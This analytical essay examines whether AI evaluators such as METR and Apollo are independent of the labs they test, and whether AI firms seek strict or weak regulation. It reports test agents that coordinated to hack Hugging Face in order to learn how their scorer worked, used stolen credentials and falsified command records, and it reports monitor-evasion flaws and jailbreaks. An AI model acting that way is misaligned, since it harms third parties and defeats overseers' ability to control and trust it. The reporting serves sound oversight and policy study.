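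METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures the capabilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and whether their developers could contain them. It grew out of Christiano's non-profit in 2023, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR relies on donations, and Britain's institute is among its funders. It accepts no payment from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free use of their models.

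Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers. One of its early grants came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Mikita Balesni, one of Apollo's first researchers, later moved to OpenAI.

| Body | Who pays | Where staff came from or went | Who grants access | Can it compel access? | Can the company limit publication? |
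|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | From OpenAI and Google DeepMind; to OpenAI | The company | No | Detailed terms are largely private |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | From OpenAI through a non-profit; to Anthropic | The company | No | Detailed terms are largely private |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | First head from within the Commission | The company, on demand if necessary | Yes, since August 2026 | No veto, but the law protects trade secrets |
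| METR | Donors and some public money; free model use from companies | Founder from OpenAI | The company | No | Yes, through redactions that vary by agreement |
| Apollo Research | Philanthropic grants at the start | To OpenAI | The company | No | Yes, it can hold back supporting evidence |

### Why dependence is severe in AI

A bank regulator that falls out with one bank still has thousands of others to examine, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered only four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so losing one would have cut its coverage by a quarter. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

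To reach this conclusion, METR's staff needed access to each company's most capable internal model and the model's raw "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working. They also needed to know how each company used and monitored its agents. None of this was public. METR let each company redact its private information, and withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of that information. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions.

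METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it wrote that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. Any careful author drops weak claims, but one who needs a company to invite them back may be a little quicker to judge an unflattering claim weak.

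This pressure affects even an evaluator who wants nothing for herself. Suppose she expects to keep her access to a company for four more years and to find five serious flaws a year, or 20 in all. She has also found something minor but embarrassing. If publishing it would raise her chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, she would miss two serious flaws on average, and she might reasonably keep quiet. If expelling her would cause the company a public scandal, the added risk might be only one point, and the expected loss would fall to a fifth of one flaw. A company's right to leave the oversight arrangement without announcing it makes expelling her less damaging to the company, and so gives her more reason to keep quiet.

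Few people have the skills to oversee AI developers, and the companies employ many of them at very high pay. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". According to METR's *Updates*, it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which may make such salaries possible. A government department has to keep within a civil-service pay structure. Recruits from the companies understand the systems, but they may also share their former colleagues' views about which dangers deserve attention.

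An evaluator who has access to a company's records may also need the company's computing power to analyze them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words) each, far more than three people could read in that time. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the records, with about $400,000 of free credits. The work would have gone much more slowly if OpenAI had not raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

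Before it began this investigation, METR had set out what a thorough one would require. According to The Decoder's summary, the requirements included running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in other situations.

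Companies have honest reasons to withhold material from evaluators. An evaluator who visits several competitors could carry secrets between them, and a leaked model could be dangerous in itself. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But a company that wants to hide something can give the same reasons, and an outsider who can't see the withheld material has trouble telling whether they are sincere.

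The overseers also rely on one another. METR receives money from the UK institute, advises the EU office, and draws on Redwood's staff. This spreads scarce expertise across several bodies but makes their checks less independent of one another.

### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer inspection in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He offered outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and employee-like access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same within a day.

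Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish on the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

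UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. This is important because readers who know about a gap can give the conclusion less weight. METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and still need the company's permission to publish.

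Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, however, whereas Anthropic admitted METR by choice. The comparison is also less reassuring than Anthropic may have intended, because Carmen Segarra was this kind of examiner at Goldman Sachs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and that a large bank gets far more examiners.

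OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher in the company to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

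Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied leaking anything.

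OpenAI responded that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns but gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. In either case, an evaluator can lose information, because employees know where the awkward documents are and some may now hesitate to mention them.

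The three had feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed, and has some freedom to choose what to examine. In a second study, METR will examine whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's safety tests and, in 2027, how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

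Six Apollo researchers have four months to find out whether models are trying to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. They will see training data, code and unfinished models, but only for the models, periods and questions OpenAI has agreed to. They can propose employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses whom, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons, but has promised not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

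Apollo controls its conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo publishes to support them. To use what an employee says, Apollo must either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, although it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. On the published terms he is right, because an ordinary safety researcher at OpenAI can question colleagues without the company choosing them for her. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says that further embedded work will follow.

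Both companies can decline to renew. Ramzanali and Lenhart also report that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Such payments would reintroduce the financial tie that METR avoids by refusing company money.

### The dispute over METR's independence

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, answered Amodei's essay by accusing the big developers of wanting a cartel. He also said that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Readers can partly check this second claim by comparing METR's list of donors with Anthropic's record of who financed it.

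Some of METR's money comes from people or institutions with a stake in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. METR's donor list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Tallinn's giving, and money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Schmidt's. It also includes individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. The list does not show how much each donor gave or whether the Jane Street donors hold Anthropic shares themselves.

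The most widely read version of the charge has weaker support. In September Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, traced a chain from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares through his foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving to METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim but says it did not check it. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, but its list doesn't rule them out, because it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose original donors METR does not name.

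Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are also hard to trace. He says they are entirely in his foundation, and Forbes reported that he and his wife had moved a stake into an unnamed non-profit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private holdings into general categories, so readers cannot tell from it whether the foundation owns part of Anthropic.

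Some of the commentary is wrong. A Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says Claude wrote nearly all of it, says Moskovitz led the 2021 round, but Tallinn did. Protos reports that METR has annualised commitments of $142 million. That figure is double the $71 million raised in six months, and donors may have pledged the money for several years. Erickson also writes that Anthropic "hired" METR. Anthropic invited METR in and gives it desks and computing, but METR says it takes no fee for its assessments.

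The best-known staff link is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities (Fortune, 2025). METR had promoted policies of this type in 2023, before most developers had one. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, used to work at Open Philanthropy. These people have known one another for years and share many opinions about AI, and Kwak would expect cultural capture under those conditions.

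METR bases its case for independence on its rules and disclosures. It says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and, in its assessments of companies, discloses any that remain. Barnes once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier developer.

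The rule leaves out investors, who may have more at stake than a junior engineer. Outsiders also can't see all the relevant information, because some of what concerns METR's funding and its relations with companies is confidential. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for this information, from public to available only to a small internal group.

Sacks is therefore right that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and to people close to its staff, but neither he nor Bass has shown that a donor influenced a finding. The donors' interests are also mixed. Tallinn gains financially if Anthropic does well, but he has spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity, and someone who believes that has a strong reason to want an honest evaluator.

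### Shared fears and adverse reports

Sacks's charge confuses agreement that AI is dangerous with agreement that Anthropic is handling the danger well. METR and Anthropic both think that people could lose control of advanced AI, with terrible results. METR could still judge Anthropic's precautions inadequate, just as a fire inspector who shares a factory owner's fear of fire can still find the exits locked.

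The shared fear could still make an evaluator lenient. If she believes that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, she may want the most careful company to stay ahead and hesitate to publish something that would help its rivals. A sceptic has to look at what METR has published about Anthropic to find out whether this happens.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems that automate AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating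 it. An evaluator merely lending its name to Anthropic would not have written this. METR's criticism did not show that the models were unsafe, since a weak argument can still have a true conclusion.

The Hugging Face investigation gave a much harsher picture of a company's agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a hacking test called ExploitGym and intended each to work alone. Some had impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found one another through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

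The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. They also worked out how to record a false command in place of the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this. OpenAI published its own account separately and let the investigators return twice when they reported gaps in the data. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a broader search.

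The terms still shaped what readers learned. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover the company's safeguards, its planned remedies, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether similar incidents had occurred. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that while drafting it had kept in mind that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

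The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, which was a weakness because it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's use of stolen credentials so mildly that METR called the result substantially misleading. The investigators spotted no deliberate lies, but they could not rule them out, or rule out that agents had altered some records before anyone copied them. A regulator that reuses a company's own tests has a similar problem, but here there was the added risk that the model would conceal something about the attack.

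The UK institute has also published unwelcome results. In May 2024 it reported that basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, had defeated the safeguards of all five language models it tested. It did not name the developers, so readers could not tell which products to avoid. In December 2025 it said that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Finding one took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Such tests can prove that a safeguard fails, but when testers find no way through, they have shown only that it resisted the methods they tried in the time they had.

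Unfavorable reports on AI companies are good evidence that oversight bodies are not simply working for those companies. But as Peltzman's model implies, such reports can't show that an overseer is free of influence. They also can't show what an evaluator chose not to study. People who came to AI because they feared losing control of it will test for that risk first, and a company that shares their fear is unlikely to tell them they have neglected fraud or privacy.

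Comparing how METR describes similar flaws at different companies would test Sacks's suspicion better than a list of donors. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and had found new weaknesses. It later found new weaknesses at OpenAI too. But the full OpenAI report is private, and in its assessment of all four companies METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them.

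## The dispute over whether AI companies want strict rules or weak ones

The companies that METR and the other evaluators examine also try to shape the laws that would require these checks. Critics call this regulatory capture, but they disagree about what the companies want. Some accuse the leading developers of seeking strict rules that smaller rivals and the makers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) cannot afford. Others accuse the industry of seeking weak rules, a federal law that would override stricter state laws, or no rules.

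### Strict rules as a barrier to rivals

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the others. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

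Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing development without stopping it. Companies would first let evaluators work inside them. Developers in the United States and other democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would eventually negotiate with China. On 30 November he added five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that under these principles the government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it.

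Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the longer post in which David Sacks made his charge against METR, the day after the September essay. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He said they would have selfish reasons to, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims and customers prefer predictable products. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would treat it as "just another bid for regulatory capture". In August he had already attacked the idea of a testing body that reports to the government. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

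The economic argument depends on fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit but a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. An audit that costs $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. The larger company might gladly pay if the audit rule removed a competitor, as Stigler would expect.

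Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the American economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help keep them. The two groups did not need to meet, and the Baptists were sincere.

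In the AI version, the Baptists are researchers and charities that fear a disaster, and the bootleggers are companies whose rivals would struggle to comply. Il Foglio describes Amodei as both. Even if he is, that doesn't make the rule a bad one. But a company that profits from a rule will care about details that sincere supporters may overlook, such as who pays. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an article in the partisan newsletter Malone News, says the big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they fought mainly over who would pay, and got the Treasury to keep paying. The newsletter describes this as capture, though the public also got inspected meat.

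Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the word "capture" because he thinks big business already has custody of the regulations "as the father". On this view, companies that wrote a regulator's rules don't need to win the regulator over. Carpenter's term "statutory" capture covers such a case. Anthropic tried to write the rules when it privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let developers pay their own evaluators. But the fact that a company wrote a rule doesn't show that the rule harms the public, and an accuser would still need a standard of the public interest to judge it against.

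### The cartel objection

Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down alone, but competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the same problem in June. Amodei himself acknowledged it, writing that it would help, "for antitrust reasons", if the government mediated or at least enabled the talks.

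Companies can have the same incentive to join a safety agreement as to join a cartel. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. If both race, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both slow down, each gets 6. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 8. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both slowed down than if they both raced. Two airlines deciding whether to keep their fares high could face the same payoffs. Both pairs of companies would want a binding agreement and would welcome government enforcement.

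High fares only harm passengers, whereas slower AI development might spare the public a disaster, though it would also harm customers by delaying products and perhaps raising prices. Settling the cartel objection therefore requires an estimate of the danger, and Amodei's is hard to check. Il Foglio notes that he predicted a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not explain how he reached this conclusion.

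The payoffs also weaken Sacks's test of sincerity. A developer who truly feared a disaster might still refuse to slow down alone, because the danger would remain and a less careful rival would take the lead.

Some critics of Amodei want more regulation than Sacks does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and to giving the head of the company currently winning the race so much influence over its pace.

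### The charge that the industry wants weak rules

The opposite accusation is that companies are using their influence to weaken regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, tracks election spending by Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives. Demand Progress adviser Colin McGlynn says that billionaire AI executives are "doling out millions to kill any safeguards", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, opposes state regulation of AI and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan for federal pre-emption, under which federal law would override state AI laws.

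A national law that pre-empts state laws could be as strict as the strictest of them, and it would spare companies the cost of complying with many different laws. But if Congress passed a weak law, or overrode the states without putting much in their place, people in states with stricter laws would lose protection they already had.

Critics point to AI companies' efforts to narrow the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister with a reputation for criticising technology companies, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some requirements. He may have changed his mind about regulation for good reasons, but he also had a stake in the result.

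### What interviews, news reports and public comments show

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

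| Means of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing for university researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
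| Status | Deference to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These counts show what experts considered important, not how often companies use each method or how well it works. The list may also have prompted some answers. Still, the counts suggest that money was not the experts' main concern. Status came up in seven interviews, including the point that politicians like being close to a "cool tech CEO", but no expert suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with finance.

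Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that the usual argument about barriers applied. One said that developers had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, so they were not yet trying to protect them. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its recent stock-market listing, according to Hot Air. The other said that a regulatory barrier hardly matters when training a model costs a billion dollars, because that cost already keeps most companies out.

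Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. There was little to capture at the time, because no American, British or European authority was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but they agreed much less on the other goals, so it would be hard to agree on a public-interest baseline for AI.

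Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted corporate tactics into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, spread across 89 of the articles. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much of AI policy companies have captured, and the way they chose and coded the articles would not have allowed it.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that experts had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in about 10 of the experts' 25 articles (40%) but only about 2 of the 75 Reuters reports (3%), so the totals depend heavily on who picked the articles.

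A reported tactic may also have failed. A chief executive's private meeting with a minister counts as an instance even if the minister ignores the advice. Some instances would not be capture under any of the definitions from Dal Bó, Carpenter and Moss, or *Brainrot*. Birhane and colleagues count disregard for existing law as a mechanism, but breaking a copyright law does not by itself change what the state does. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people coded each article separately. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

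The study is better evidence about the range of tactics and the arguments used with them. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. These counts fit the charge that companies want weak rules, but the Reuters sample ended in March 2025, so it leaves out what the companies asked for in 2026.

Public comments to federal agencies are a more direct record of what companies tell officials. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited relatively little evidence in their comments. Trade associations cited about two-thirds more sources than individual businesses in comments of the same length, and over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations. They did not record which policies each comment supported,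 so their data cannot show whether companies asked for strict rules or weak ones.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 had industry clients, and the number of AI lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. They also cite reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But lobbying totals combine companies that want different things, and in the 2026 congressional elections two groups funded with AI money campaigned against each other.

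The spending and results below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit. The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation in place of state rules | Stricter regulation |
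| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a lower count by CNBC, based on official filings up to 20 October. CNBC's figures are about $34 million for Leading the Future's network and $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards. Both counts put the supporters of stricter rules slightly ahead, which is evidence against the view that AI money only buys weak regulation.

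Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In its best-known contest, a Democratic primary, it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law. Public First's side spent about $15 million to support him, and he lost 39% to 35%. But OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

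Equal spending doesn't give the two sides equal power, because a donor can block a federal law with fewer allies than it takes to pass one. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Leading the Future's spokesman made much the same point after the election when he said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

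The companies' public positions are also mixed. Anthropic backed state laws that require developers to disclose safety information: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI wanted only federal regulation in June, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), though it stressed that it was independent of the group its president was funding. In September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for compulsory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, Malone News reports. Meta, which makes open models, set up its own political group partly to oppose state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

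There is good evidence that some leading AI companies want strict rules and that others in the industry want weak ones. This does not prove capture, because donors do not always get the rules they want, and the public might want the same rules.

### Who would bear the costs

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a start-up with ten employees could not comply with rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size. The laws Anthropic has backed don't fit this description well. According to Lawfare, Amodei replied that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply key provisions only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Start-ups dispute that this protects them. For instance, a start-up that builds on a larger company's model may have to answer its customers' questions about compliance even if the law exempts it.

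Medium-sized developers are more exposed to audit costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If a law required checks on that scale, the $200 million annual cost would take 40% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. No law mentioned here requires this, but the cost of complying would depend heavily on what regulators accepted as an adequate audit.

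Townhall names Meta as the rival with the most to lose from a federal approval process, but also says that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily pay for audits. The threat to Meta is instead that a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. An agency with the power to withdraw dangerous models might refuse to approve a release it could never undo. A refusal would hurt Meta much more than Anthropic, which keeps its models on computers it controls, but it could also protect the public if the danger were real.

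A single law can be strict for one company and weak for another. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law that requires what they already do. Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million a year on safety tests and its rival spends $20 million. A law that requires $80 million of testing costs the leader nothing extra and the rival another $60 million. The rival will rightly call this a barrier to entry, and a safety advocate may rightly complain that the most powerful developer has not had to change anything.

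### Agreement about China and catastrophe

An official can side with either group of companies without taking money from anyone. Someone who thinks the United States must beat China at AI will tend to oppose rules that slow American companies down. Sacks warned that China would win if a federal body tested models before release, and Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". An official who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe will be more willing to accept Amodei's proposals.

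Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. The rule's expected benefit is 20 units. An official also thinks that losing the lead to China would do 400 units of harm. If she believes the rule raises the chance of losing the lead by two points, the expected harm is 8 units and she supports the rule. If she believes it raises the chance by eight points, the expected harm is 32 units and she opposes it. A suspicious observer would think she was captured by Anthropic in the first case and by Leading the Future's donors in the second, even though the two cases differ only in her honest estimate of how much the rule raises that chance.

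Sacks feared that regulation would hand victory to China, but the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said Amodei wanted to hold China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper's claim that Amodei's plan would preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Amodei both fears a catastrophe and supports limits on chip exports, so he can appeal to officials who worry about either catastrophe or China.

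Such beliefs make officials easier to persuade, and companies hold much of the evidence. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks wrote to Amodei and Altman. Officials who can't examine unreleased models have to rely on what companies choose to tell them about the models' dangers and about how far ahead of China the companies are. Wei and colleagues report, based on one interview and a press article, that companies regularly used the race with China to argue against regulation. If a company knowingly exaggerated the dangers of AI or the threat from China to get a rule that harmed the public, this could meet even Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

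Voters' opinions are another possible explanation. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good. A newly elected member of Congress who votes for stricter rules may be returning a favor to Public First, acting on her own fears, or doing what most of her voters want.

### How to tell interest from conviction

Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, and kept doing so as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. If he only wanted to protect a leading position, he would have had no reason to start so early. But a company that is behind can also gain if regulation slows the leader, so his consistency doesn't rule out self-interest. His continued support would be better evidence of conviction if strict rules came to hurt only Anthropic.

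A company's promises are better evidence of its motives when keeping them would hurt its business. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Amodei's offer to admit evaluators, which binds his own company, from his requests for common limits and a global agreement, which would also bind its competitors. Anthropic has since said that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is some of the voluntary restraint that Sacks asked for. To judge how much Anthropic gave up, outsiders would need to know whether the model was otherwise ready to train and whether the delay lost the company any customers. If Anthropic needed to delay anyway, for example because it was short of chips, outsiders could infer nothing about its motives from the delay.

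The same tests apply to companies that oppose regulation. A company that sincerely objects to fifty different state laws should accept a strict national law, while one that wants less regulation will oppose that too. A company that says it is worried about China should also support measures that would slow China down at some cost to the company, such as limits on sales to Chinese customers.

The most useful evidence would be what companies ask for in private when a rule would improve safety but hurt their business, or the reverse. Legislators could publish the amendments that each company proposes. If Anthropic supported a test that its own next model was likely to fail, or opposed a rule that would hurt Meta without making anyone safer, self-interest would not explain its position well. If it fought only for the parts of a bill that burdened its rivals, its safety concerns might still be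 sincere, but they would not explain those choices.

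## Which safeguards work when nobody is bribed

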